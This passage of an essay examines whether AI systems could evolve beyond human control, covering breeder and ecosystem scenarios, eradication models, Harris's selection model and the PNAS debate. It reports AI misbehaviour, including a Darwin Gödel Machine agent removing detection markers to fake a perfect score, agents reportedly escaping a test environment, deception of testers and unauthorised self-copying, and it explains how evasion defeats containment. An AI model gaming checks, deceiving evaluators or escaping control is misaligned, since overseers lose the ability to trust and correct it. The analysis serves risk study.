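Formal models have since appeared. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) starts from Cowen's premise that humans, at least initially, allocate computing power and so decide which lines of AI grow. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) assumes that alignment, meaning AI behaviour that benefits humans, reduces an AI's immediate reproduction. Alignment may also strengthen people's capacity to support AI, but in this model selection favours it only if the benefits return to the systems that helped with some minimum accuracy. Below that level, selection favours no alignment at all. If people can't tell which systems are helping them, they therefore can't rely on selection to produce helpful ones.

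Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that AI agents can evolve to be less accurate when buyers don't check their answers. Twenty agents, all running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different written instructions, answered arithmetic problems for 100 units of currency each. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another market mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Their instructions came to include lines such as "Silence is mandatory", because skipping the working saved tokens, and accuracy fell from 37%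 to 10%.

The agents did not know the rules and received no feedback, so they could not have planned any of this. Pilgrim and colleagues say that the cheap, useless agents resemble Hendrycks's selfish AIs. But the experiment supports Cowen equally well, since the market that penalized mistakes produced accurate agents. The danger arises when buyers care about a quality but do not check or pay for it.

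### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* in the journal PNAS. They use "evolvable AI" to mean AI systems that can evolve by selection because they get copied with heritable variation. The abstract, which appears in The Living Library, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans decide which systems get copied, as farmers do with cattle, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems copy themselves and no human decides which survive.

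Breeding is already common. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder improves the instructions for language models by repeatedly varying and selecting them, and AutoML-Zero rediscovered core ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs from basic mathematical operations. Ecosystems have so far existed mainly in isolated experiments such as Tierra, in which self-copying programs competed for computer memory and some became parasites. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation" (quoted in The NESS's *Evolving AI*, 2026).

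Those who give this warning see some current techniques as moving towards an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Because the agents write code, they can also become better at improving themselves. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that this is breeding, because humans still set the tests.

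Even breeding may be riskier with AI than with cattle. Farmers select cows for milk, which doesn't help the cows escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control", in the paper's words, which Boudry quotes. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare disasters. A tester who tries 10,000 cases has about a 1% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million. If the system then answers ten million requests a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day. Deception makes testing harder still, because developers who discard every model they catch deceiving them will keep any that deceived them successfully, along with the honest ones.

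The breeding scenario could also gradually become the ecosystem scenario. A company may select for obedience, but if it publishes its model, others can copy and modify it and may prefer versions that hold users' attention or get past filters. Accounts differ on how close the ecosystem scenario is. KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a statement from Steels's academy, says that agents already multiply and launch themselves on the internet. According to The Brighter Side of News, the paper says that known agents are not capable of full self-replication, though the same researchers wrote in July that AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting.

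### Inheriting skills and borrowing parts

Taylor and Dorin expected future machines to inherit acquired traits, and some AI models already can. Developers can store what a model learns from extra training in an adapter, a small set of added parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and load it into other copies of the same model. They can also merge two models by combining their parameters.

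Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare the exchange of ready-made modules to horizontal gene transfer, in which a bacterium acquires a gene, such as one for antibiotic resistance, from another lineage. An AI agent could find a module in a public code library. It would have an advantage over bacteria, because a language model can reason about which function would help it before looking for a module.

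Borrowing matters most for abilities that need many parts working together. Random mutation would have to produce all the parts, including those that are useless on their own, whereas a borrowed module is already complete. Borrowing also makes inventions harder to eliminate, because a technique can survive the destruction of one line of AI systems if other lines have already copied it.

### Danger before human-level intelligence

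Much of the debate about AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans at every cognitive task. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI that can keep evolving greater complexity may be a more important milestone. In a statement titled *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates mammals. An unintelligent system could also exploit human weaknesses, such as an appetite for sugar and a desire for affection. Cyanobacteria changed the world without manipulation, by releasing oxygen as a by-product of photosynthesis, which made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life.

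These examples show that an organism can do great harm without intelligence. But they are poor precedents for complete replacement, because mammals survived rabies, and microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and animal guts.

The HUN-REN statement argues more generally that AI and humans share resources, so an efficient self-copying system will "sooner or later" take what people need to survive. A program that began with a trillionth of the world's electricity and doubled its use every month would need all of it after 40 months, but it would fill every computer it could reach long before then. To keep growing, it would need machines that could build more computers, or people willing to build them.

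### When eradication breeds resistance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry base their paper's argument about control on the example of antibiotics. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that imperfect containment of an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it selects most strongly for the ability to evade containment. They expect the same of attempts to control evolvable AI, unless those attempts are 100% effective.

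Suppose a million copies of a self-copying program are running, and a scanner can recognise all but ten of them. In one sweep it deletes 99.9% of those it recognises, leaving about 1,000 recognisable copies and the ten hidden ones. The survivors multiply a thousandfold before the next sweep, to about a million recognisable copies and 10,000 hidden ones. After another sweep and another thousandfold increase, there are about a million recognisable copies and ten million hidden ones. The third sweep therefore deletes only about 9% of the population, compared with 99.9% in the first.

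This outcome depends on the pause between sweeps and on the ten copies that could hide from the start. Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a population heading for extinction adapts in time to survive. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Evolutionary rescue* that conservationists hope for it in threatened species, while doctors try to prevent it in infections.

A simple calculation shows when eradication should work. Let each copy make new ones at rate b, and let defenders delete copies at rate d. If d is smaller than b, the population grows despite the deletions, even without any evolution. If d is larger, a population of N copies shrinks towards zero, and makes about bN/(d − b) new copies on the way. If each new copy has a probability u of evading deletion and founding a lasting line, the expected number of escapes is

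ubN/(d − b)

and the probability of no escape is e raised to minus that number.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* says that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If 10,000 agents each copy themselves once a day, defenders delete copies at twice that rate, and u is one in a million, the expected number of escapes is 0.01, so eradication has a 99% chance of success. With ten million copies, the expected number is ten and escape is almost certain. If there are only 10,000 copies but defenders delete them at just 1.1 times the rate of copying, the chance of an escape rises to nearly 10%.

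Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it starts early and removes copies much faster than they multiply. People eradicated smallpox, for example, without vaccinating everyone. *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes* gives initial population size and rate of decline as the main influences on whether a population survives. Combining unrelated defences also helps. If one copy in a million can evade each of two defences, and the two abilities are independent, only one in a trillion can evade both. Doctors treat HIV with several drugs at once for the same reason.

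AI could change these calculations by making evasion much more likely. A program that detected the deletions might rewrite itself or copy a hiding technique. If u were one in a thousand, the expected number of escapes from 10,000 copies would again be ten. Medicine has a similar problem when a drug itself induces resistance, and *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment* argues for gentler treatment in such cases.

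Defenders could also conclude too soon that they had succeeded. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, describe a U-shaped curve, in which a rescued population falls before it recovers. *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* notes that a treated cancer may become undetectable just as resistant cells begin to take over. But a program that escaped notice by running rarely and using little power would also spread slowly and take little from anyone.

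### A possible major transition

Szathmáry and Maynard Smith made the idea of major transitions famous in a 1995 book. A major transition is a change in evolution that creates a new kind of reproducing individual, as when single cells joined into bodies. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) puts the number at seven or eight in nearly four billion years. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see early signs of another in AI systems, which are becoming more complex and gaining new forms of heredity through adapters and merges, and in teams of agents, which are starting to function as units. But they acknowledge that humans still maintain the systems and that deployment policies still limit their evolution.

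Teams of AI agents offer little evidence for this warning. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is stored and transmitted from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. A team of agents that people assemble for one task and then disband has no offspring. Teams would become such units only if whole teams produced new teams that inherited their features.

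Earlier transitions also left much of the older life in place. Bodies are made of cells, and single-celled organisms still flourish outside them. Szathmáry warned in the HUN-REN statement that, if people fail to act, evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans", and the earlier transitions resemble domination more than replacement.

### Safeguards and measurable thresholds

The paper's main recommendation is absolute, central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. The Brighter Side of News lists more specific measures. AI systems would need human approval before deploying or hosting themselves. Developers would trace and review adapters and merged models, because these carry inherited traits. Routine tests would penalize deception so that selection works against it. The paper also recommends licensing, staged releases, audits and ways for humans to override a system.

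Absolute control is already impossible for models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall every copy. But the calculation for eradication suggests that weaker measures are still worthwhile. Approval requirements would reduce the initial number of self-copying systems and slow their reproduction, and both would improve the chances of eliminating any that escaped.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, welcomed the distinction between breeders and ecosystems in July but thought that regulators could not enforce it without measurable thresholds. They proposed assessing five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

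- whether it can replicate or start new instances of itself without human help;
- whether its instructions, memories, adapters, tools or code persist in later versions;
- whether it can vary them, for example by rewriting, further training or merging;
- whether rewards, benchmarks, sales, user engagement or evasion of controls favour some variants over others;
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computing, robots or other outside resources.

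The list adds independent reproduction and access to the outside world to Lewontin's conditions. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, like a breeder's pedigrees. Developers could not release a system that acquired cloud computing on its own or deployed itself without supervision. They would need the ability to revoke every variant and would have to pass shutdown tests they had specified in advance.

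Most of these thresholds are prohibitions, and Rana and Singh do not give a number for how much evolvability is too much. One candidate is a system's fitness, counting only the copies it makes without human approval. The population can grow on its own if this number is above one, but every unapproved line eventually dies out if it stays below one. Epidemiologists use the same threshold to judge whether an outbreak will spread. Developers could estimate the number in a sealed test environment, but the estimate would be too low if the system detected the test and copied itself less.

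## The reply that humans breed AI and can keep it tame

As long as AI systems make few copies of themselves without human approval, people decide which ones multiply. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks gave this fact too little weight. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but deny that this will make AI systems selfish. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, and it produced docile animals such as the cocker spaniel. They argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that AI evolves, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

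### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich borrow the idea of a Darwinian space from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. Each evolving population is a point in this space, and its position shows how closely it resembles a textbook case of natural selection. The axes include how faithfully parents copy themselves, whether small changes in design usually make small differences to success, how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck, and whether the body has specialised reproductive cells. Most animals are close to the textbook case. Human empires are a marginal case, because they grow and compete but don't clearly have offspring.

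Boudry and Friederich consider AI very different from animals. Developers take ideas from rival companies, so AI lineages mix, and engineers can plan large changes from one version to the next. They also criticize Hendrycks for never saying whether the variation would come from copying errors or from deliberate changes. They consider foresight the most important difference. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and they choose which results to keep.

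AI evolution could be dangerous even if it differs greatly from textbook natural selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect borrowing and planned leaps to help make AI evolve faster than organisms. The argument that AI can be kept tame therefore has to rest on the last difference, that humans do the selecting.

### What separates a dog from a wolf

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Dogs bred by their owners meet this definition, unlike wolves. House cats are a doubtful case because most choose their own mates. A domesticated animal that escapes and breeds on its own is called feral.

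Control of reproduction matters because breeders favor different traits from those that help animals survive and reproduce in the wild. In the wild, an instinct to stay alive and gather resources almost always raises fitness. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat AI systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking the same way.

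They don't claim that domesticated AI would be safe, since that depends on what the breeder wants. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

An intelligent enough system might work out what developers were looking for and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to have produced the selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever noticing and correcting the trend. They know of no good reason to expect this. They set aside catastrophes in which a deceptive system arises some other way, because natural selection would not be the cause. They admit that this would be little consolation.

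### Why markets might favour helpful systems

Hendrycks expects competition to override what individual developers want. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete for passengers, who want to arrive safely, and flying has become much safer. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures at the airline, and the settlements helped to bankrupt it. Early critics of nuclear power predicted that competition would erode safety standards, but nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy. By the same reasoning, companies should end up building obedient AI if customers and regulators want it.

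Boudry and Friederich consider two ways in which AI differs from reactors and aircraft. Regulators can list the main ways a reactor fails, such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI system could fail in too many ways to list. Engineers also don't understand the inner workings of AI systems as well as they understand those of an aircraft. Boudry and Friederich concede that both differences make regulation harder, but see no reason why either would favour selfishness. Farmers bred plants and animals for millennia without knowing any genetics, though the results were sometimes bad, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous.

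The comparison with aviation is only partly encouraging. A crash is public and immediate, and it kills the airline's own customers, whereas the loss of human control over AI could take years to become visible and would affect people who had never bought the product. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, agents became less accurate when mistakes had no consequences for them. Nuclear power is the closer comparison, because an accident can harm people who buy nothing from the plant, and in that industry strict regulators supplemented market pressure.

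*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that selection for usefulness is the opposite of selection for dominance. It warns, however, that selection makes AI systems too eager to please. Chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions, and some of those users have killed themselves.

### What selection acts on during training

The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that AI development contains the kind of competition that gave animals their drives. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) points out that natural selection acts on whole organisms, each of which must survive to reproduce. Developers select parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, model designs that learn efficiently, and training procedures that reliably give useful results. In a typical training run, a program repeatedly measures the model's error on some task and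 adjusts millions or billions of parameters to reduce it. This process doesn't involve a population of competing models, and the adjustments don't depend on how long the model will stay in use.

Drexler also doubts that AI systems have the continuous identity that self-preservation requires. One application may start dozens of models for a single task and stop them when it is done. Models can still imitate a will to survive, because they learn from text by people who have one. Drexler thinks developers can change such learned patterns more easily than they could change a basic drive. He still considers AI dangerous, because selecting it for pleasing people could itself have catastrophic effects. Social media feeds, for example, did harm because they held people's attention, as companies had tuned them to do.

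Drexler's account fits training better than it fits what happens afterwards. Companies keep some finished models and retire others, and customers choose between them, so the features of a whole model do affect how many copies of it run. Hendrycks located natural selection at this stage. Drexler acknowledges in a note that economic pressures on AI systems and companies could produce self-preserving behaviour, and warns readers about these pressures.

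### The concession about feral AI

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably evolve a drive to survive and dominate, and would resist attempts to switch them off. They illustrate this with Robotic Park, a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. The army walls off ten thousand square miles around a robot factory and lets millions of robots fight for control of the factory. The winners program its 3D printers to make their offspring, and the robots become steadily deadlier.

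AI systems might also escape human control and then direct their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich say that this wouldn't be blind selection either, since the systems would choose their successors with foresight. They suggest that natural selection may be losing importance on Earth as intelligence replaces it. But dogs are tame because humans chose which dogs would breed. If AI systems chose their own successors, humans would have no more control over the outcome than dogs had over their breeding. Even if this process shouldn't be called natural selection, it could still end in the replacement of humans.

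### The exchange in *PNAS*

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the same distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution in *Evolvable AI*, but find the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring. Boudry answered them in May 2026 in Quillette, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and then in a letter to *PNAS*. Their reply appeared on 2 July, and Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds to it. Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, but they disagree about how near the danger is and how well breeding protects against it.

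**Many breeders.** Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that selection by the thousands of people who can modify a published model "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders and no central plan, and that people who breed AI for bad purposes are still breeding it, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. Boudry also argues that breeders with different aims are less likely to converge on one selfish type.

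The July reply did not return to this point. Boudry is right that having many breeders is different from having none, but the argument from diversity isn't much comfort, because one careless or malicious breeder could release a self-copying system that the others couldn't recall. Boudry thinks somebody will probably release one eventually.

**Intelligence and docility.** In contrasting AI with cattle, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also says that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control. Boudry denies that selecting for intelligence must make AI harder to control, and gives the chess computer as a counterexample. Programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the best now far surpass any grandmaster but are no harder to control. Boudry argues that a desire to dominate has to come from either deliberate programming or thousands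 of generations of blind selection.

Müller and colleagues repeated in July that usefulness trades off against controllability, but did not discuss chess. A good answer would have been that a chess program's skill is useless away from the board, while an agent that can write code and find its way around computer networks has much of what it would need to copy itself. A reader commenting on Boudry's rejoinder described an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the reader's account is accurate, systems that people had bred to be helpful escaped without generations of blind selection.

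Boudry grants that people will probably have to judge complex AI systems by behaviour alone, and that this carries some risk, but points out that breeders worked this way until genetic engineering. This answers only part of the objection, because Müller, Steels and Szathmáry were worried about rare, catastrophic failures, which breeders of dogs and potatoes did not have to consider. Farmers stop planting a poisonous potato after it sickens the people who eat it, whereas a hidden fault in an AI model is present in every copy.

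Language models sometimes deceive people in tests. Boudry regards this as storytelling, in which a model that learned from human writing produces deceitful text where a human character would deceive. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver. A moth doesn't know that its wings mimic something else, but the genes for those wings spread because the mimicry works. Boudry sees no such benefit for a language model, because fooling people once it is in use doesn't affect its future copying. Companies also retrain models that they catch deceiving.

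Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry answered that the deception serves no selfish goal, but people can lose control to a system that has no goals of its own. Boudry's claim about copying also leaves out pre-release tests, where fooling people can help a model survive and leave successors. This resembles the moth's situation, and the model need not know about it any more than the moth does. How much this advantage matters depends on how often testers catch the deception.

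**Precaution.** Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they think it is right to plan for the worst that experts predict. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power prolonged the burning of fossil fuels, which kill far more people than nuclear power does, and several countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots that the disease itself caused more often.

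But the passage of the declaration that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry quote refers to "cost-effective measures", which wouldn't include policies that did more harm than good. Boudry also notes that Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would have few drawbacks, and both sides support it. Using the principle to defend absolute central control over AI reproduction would be more contentious, because such control would restrict everyone who modifies a published model.

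The April paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry said in July that they meant people knew the routes by which new diseases emerge and could have regulated them better. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

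Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and in which they did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledged that these abilities had not evolved, but argued that such systems could now begin to evolve outside human control. Boudry's rejoinder does not address the experiments, which are the most important evidence in the exchange because the argument from domestication depends on humans controlling reproduction.

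### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry chose the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of AI development moving away from breeding, so it is a fair test of the disagreement. Jenny Zhang and colleagues built it in 2025. They began with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code, and repeated these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores have a better chance, and so do those with few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
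2. A language model studies records of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement. The edited copy is its child.
4. The child attempts tasks from a benchmark, either SWE-bench, which consists of real software faults to repair, or Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

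After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original.

The agents produce the variation and pass it on in their code, while the researchers control the selection. The researchers chose the benchmarks, wrote the rule for picking parents, and provided a language model that didn't change. Boudry is therefore right that this is breeding. The system lacks two of the five properties that Rana and Singh want regulators to check, because the agents can't start copies of themselves outside the experiment and the researchers limited their access to the outside world.

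Rana and Singh describe a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run and can also update the underlying model. People acting as breeders therefore have fewer natural opportunities to inspect a new version and decide whether to keep it.

Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the researchers had complete control over which agents reproduced, they did not always get what they wanted. In one experiment, they wanted agents to stop falsely claiming to have used software tools. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' program used to detect false claims. The researchers discovered this by examining what the agent had done, but their scoring rule would have favoured that agent.

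### Forty years of computer viruses

Computer viruses and worms are the closest existing thing to feral AI. Both copy themselves from machine to machine, and worms can do it without anyone opening a file. Boudry calls them a natural experiment that has run since the 1980s. They have had billions of machines to infect, and some alter their own code to avoid detection, but they have not taken over the internet. A new virus spreads until defenders learn to recognise it, and then it declines. Boudry expects the same struggle with feral AI, with people using tame AI systems to hunt the feral ones. Boudry also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

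Viruses can spread faster than human defenders can respond. In January 2003, the Slammer worm doubled its numbers about every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. It soon clogged the networks it travelled on, but within ten minutes it still reached at least 75,000 machines, roughly 90% of those vulnerable. Slammer did limited damage because it could infect only machines running certain Microsoft database software, restarting a machine removed it, and it could not find other weaknesses to exploit.

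Slammer could not improve, and neither can most other malicious programs. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because the copies don't vary. Viruses that alter their own code mostly disguise it, for example by encrypting each copy with a different key, and the underlying program works as before. New abilities have come from people writing new viruses. The past forty years are therefore good evidence that defenders can contain self-copying software that people design, but weak evidence about software that could redesign itself after each defeat without waiting for a person to find the next weakness.

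AI systems, however, are much harder to hide than a worm like Slammer, which was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet. A large language model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs expensive chips to run at a useful speed, so defenders would have fewer machines to watch and more traffic to notice. This advantage will shrink if smaller models become capable enough.

Feral AI would also start from domesticated ancestors. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in the wild, but many have returned to it anyway, to people's frustration. An escaped AI system might be helpful and obedient at first. Once nobody was selecting for obedience, variants that ignored commands to stop would outlast those that complied.

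### A model in which humans set fitness

The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris has worked out mathematically what could happen if humans kept control of reproduction while AI systems designed their own successors. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, each program m has a fitness f_m, which is the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants. Q_nm is the probability that program m designs program n as its successor. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the amount of program n in the next generation is

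y_n(t+1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

People control f but not Q, because each program determines what it designs. Mutations are the main difference from biology. Changes to DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, so a population wanders among similar types. A self-designing program can produce something quite unlike itself. Harris also assumes that no design ever recurs, so the possible programs form an endlessly branching tree.

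Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program designs a worse successor, people can withhold computing power, but they have no better program to give it to. The fittest program also need not have the most descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and descendants with a fitness of 1.5. After ten generations, A's line has doubled and B's has grown about 38-fold. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's line its lineage exponent, and shows that this, rather than immediate fitness, determines which lines last. A breeder who judges programs only by their present performance could misjudge how their lines will grow.

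Harris also gives two conditions under which fitness does rise. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. Once a good design is found, it then can't be lost. Its locked copies multiply at a constant rate and outgrow everything less fit. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value that any program in the tree can reach. Without the upper limit, a large share of the population may stay at low fitness.

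High fitness is good for people only if it measures what they want. Harris considers a fitness that is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving human evaluators, and assumes that programs inherit the two independently. Under the same conditions as before, both ability and deception approach their maximum, even though humans allocate all the computing power. Boudry and Friederich saw no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations while developers are watching, but Harris gives one that applies if deception increases fitness.

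Whether selection favors deception depends on how often evaluators detect it. Suppose a deceptive program gets 10% more computing power than an equally able honest one, but gets none if evaluators catch it. If they catch a fraction q of deceptive programs, the average deceptive program gets 1.1(1 − q) times as much as the honest one. Selection therefore favors deception if q is below 1/11, or about 9%, and honesty if q is higher. Boudry observes that companies retrain models they catch deceiving, which is reassuring if they catch enough of them.

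Harris's model doesn't show that AI systems would come to want power, since a program could deceive evaluators about the quality of its work and have no other harmful trait. The programs in the model also don't communicate, merge, borrow from one another or react to what people do, although both sides of the *PNAS* exchange expect AI systems to share improvements widely. Borrowing could spread either a deceptive technique or a correction faster.

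A low average level of harm may not be enough, either. Harris shows that if one bad program can cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome can be disastrous even when nearly all programs have almost the highest possible fitness. Faster adaptation also makes the evaluators' job harder. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) finds that, if learning is effective enough, systems that inherit acquired improvements adapt faster than those that evolve by ordinary Darwinian evolution, and systems that direct their own evolution adapt faster still. It warns that AI that also improves how it improves itself could become increasingly hard to control, particularly if people evaluate it badly.

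Harris suggests using automatic tests with objective answers, instead of human judgement, to allocate computing power among programs. Programs would then gain nothing by charming or misleading a human evaluator. They could still learn to cheat the test, as the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the markers.

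## The argument that carbon chemistry is hard to beat

AI systems that escaped their human breeders would still have to outgrow organisms to replace them. A bacterium can build another bacterium from sugar, water and a few dissolved minerals, at the temperature of its surroundings, while repairing its own parts. Some critics of the replacement prediction doubt that any machine will match this, because they think carbon compounds in water are close to the best possible material for a system that has to maintain itself.

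In *The universal nature of biochemistry* (2001), the microbiologist Norman Pace argued that life anywhere in the universe would probably use carbon. Pace thought that proteins, sugars and nucleic acids would probably also appear there, because they are the working parts most likely to form from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. If Pace is right, DNA-based organisms owe their success partly to their chemistry, not only to having come first.

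### What carbon bonds allow

A chemistry that supports life needs a great variety of molecules that stay intact until they are needed and then react readily. It also needs a liquid in which they can dissolve and meet. *On the Potential of Silicon as a Building Block for Life* (Petkowski, Bains and Seager, 2020) uses these requirements to compare carbon with silicon, the closest alternative.

Each carbon atom can form four bonds, including strong ones with other carbon atoms, so carbon forms long chains, branches and rings. Carbon and hydrogen form a practically unlimited number of compounds, while nitrogen and hydrogen form only three stable ones. Chains of carbon and hydrogen alone are not very reactive, but atoms of other elements, mainly oxygen and nitrogen, provide places along the chain for reactions. Carbon also forms double bonds easily. Scientific American's *Shine on you crazy diamond*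 explains that silicon rarely does, because its atoms are so large that their outer electrons can't get close enough to form them.

Many carbon compounds last because they react slowly, even when the reaction would release energy. Ethane, a gas with two carbon atoms in each molecule, burns well, but it can stay mixed with oxygen at 200°C without reacting. The molecules must first get over an energy barrier, which a spark helps them do. By contrast, disilane, which has silicon atoms in place of ethane's carbon, bursts into flame in air at 0°C.

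Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular reactions in cells by lowering the energy needed to start them. They let a cell burn sugar at body temperature in what Scientific American's *Could silicon be the basis for alien life forms* calls "controlled steps", and capture some of the energy released. The physicist Novoselov (2009), in *Beyond the wonder material*, suggests that carbon suits life because it combines strength with flexibility. Bonds between carbon atoms are exceptionally strong, but chemical reactions can easily change carbon's bonds with other elements.

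Burning sugar produces water and carbon dioxide, a gas that dissolves in blood, leaves through the lungs and returns to plants through the air. *Why Carbon?*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, points out that burning a silicon version of sugar would leave solid silica, the main ingredient of sand. A person breathes out roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. The same number of silicon atoms would make about 1.4 kilograms of sand, which the body would have to remove from every cell.

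### Silicon in rocks and in chips

The astrophysicist Julius Scheiner proposed silicon-based life in 1891. Silicon is the second most common element in the Earth's crust and, like carbon, can form four bonds. Chemists have made chains with as many as 500 silicon–silicon bonds in a row. Petkowski and colleagues reject the common view that silicon chemistry is monotonous.

But most of this silicon chemistry can't survive in water. A bond between silicon and oxygen is about twice as strong as one between two silicon atoms, so silicon compounds in water tend to break down into silica. Turning the silica back into anything else takes a great deal of energy. Carbon's bonds with oxygen and with other carbon atoms are about equally strong, so carbon is less likely to get stuck in one form. Petkowski and colleagues conclude that "silicon chemistry is the chemistry of rocks". Known organisms use silicon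 only as silica and the closely related silicic acid.

Silicon is also a poor basis for life in liquids other than water. The researchers were surprised to find that more silicon compounds are stable in concentrated sulfuric acid than in water, but they still expect carbon to dominate any life there. Most silicon compounds would survive in liquid nitrogen, but hardly any would dissolve. Reactions would also be extremely slow. A common rule of thumb is that reactions slow by a factor of two to three for every 10°C drop in temperature. If that held down to −196°C, a reaction would be between three million and twenty billion times slower than at 20°C.

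None of this counts against computers, because a chip uses silicon as a solid crystal that electrons move through, and the crystal doesn't have to dissolve or digest anything. Silicon's strong attraction to oxygen even helps, because chipmakers can grow a thin layer of silica on the crystal as insulation. Petkowski and colleagues give good reasons to think that nobody will build a working cell by replacing its carbon with silicon, but they don't address whether an industry of chips, motors and furnaces could outgrow cells.

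### Parts that assemble and repair themselves

Most of a cell's parts come together without anything holding them in place. A ribosome links amino acids into a chain, which folds into a protein, sometimes with help from other proteins. The protein sticks to molecules whose shape and electric charge match its own. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes this as selective stickiness and says that parts that stuck to everything would form "messy blobs".

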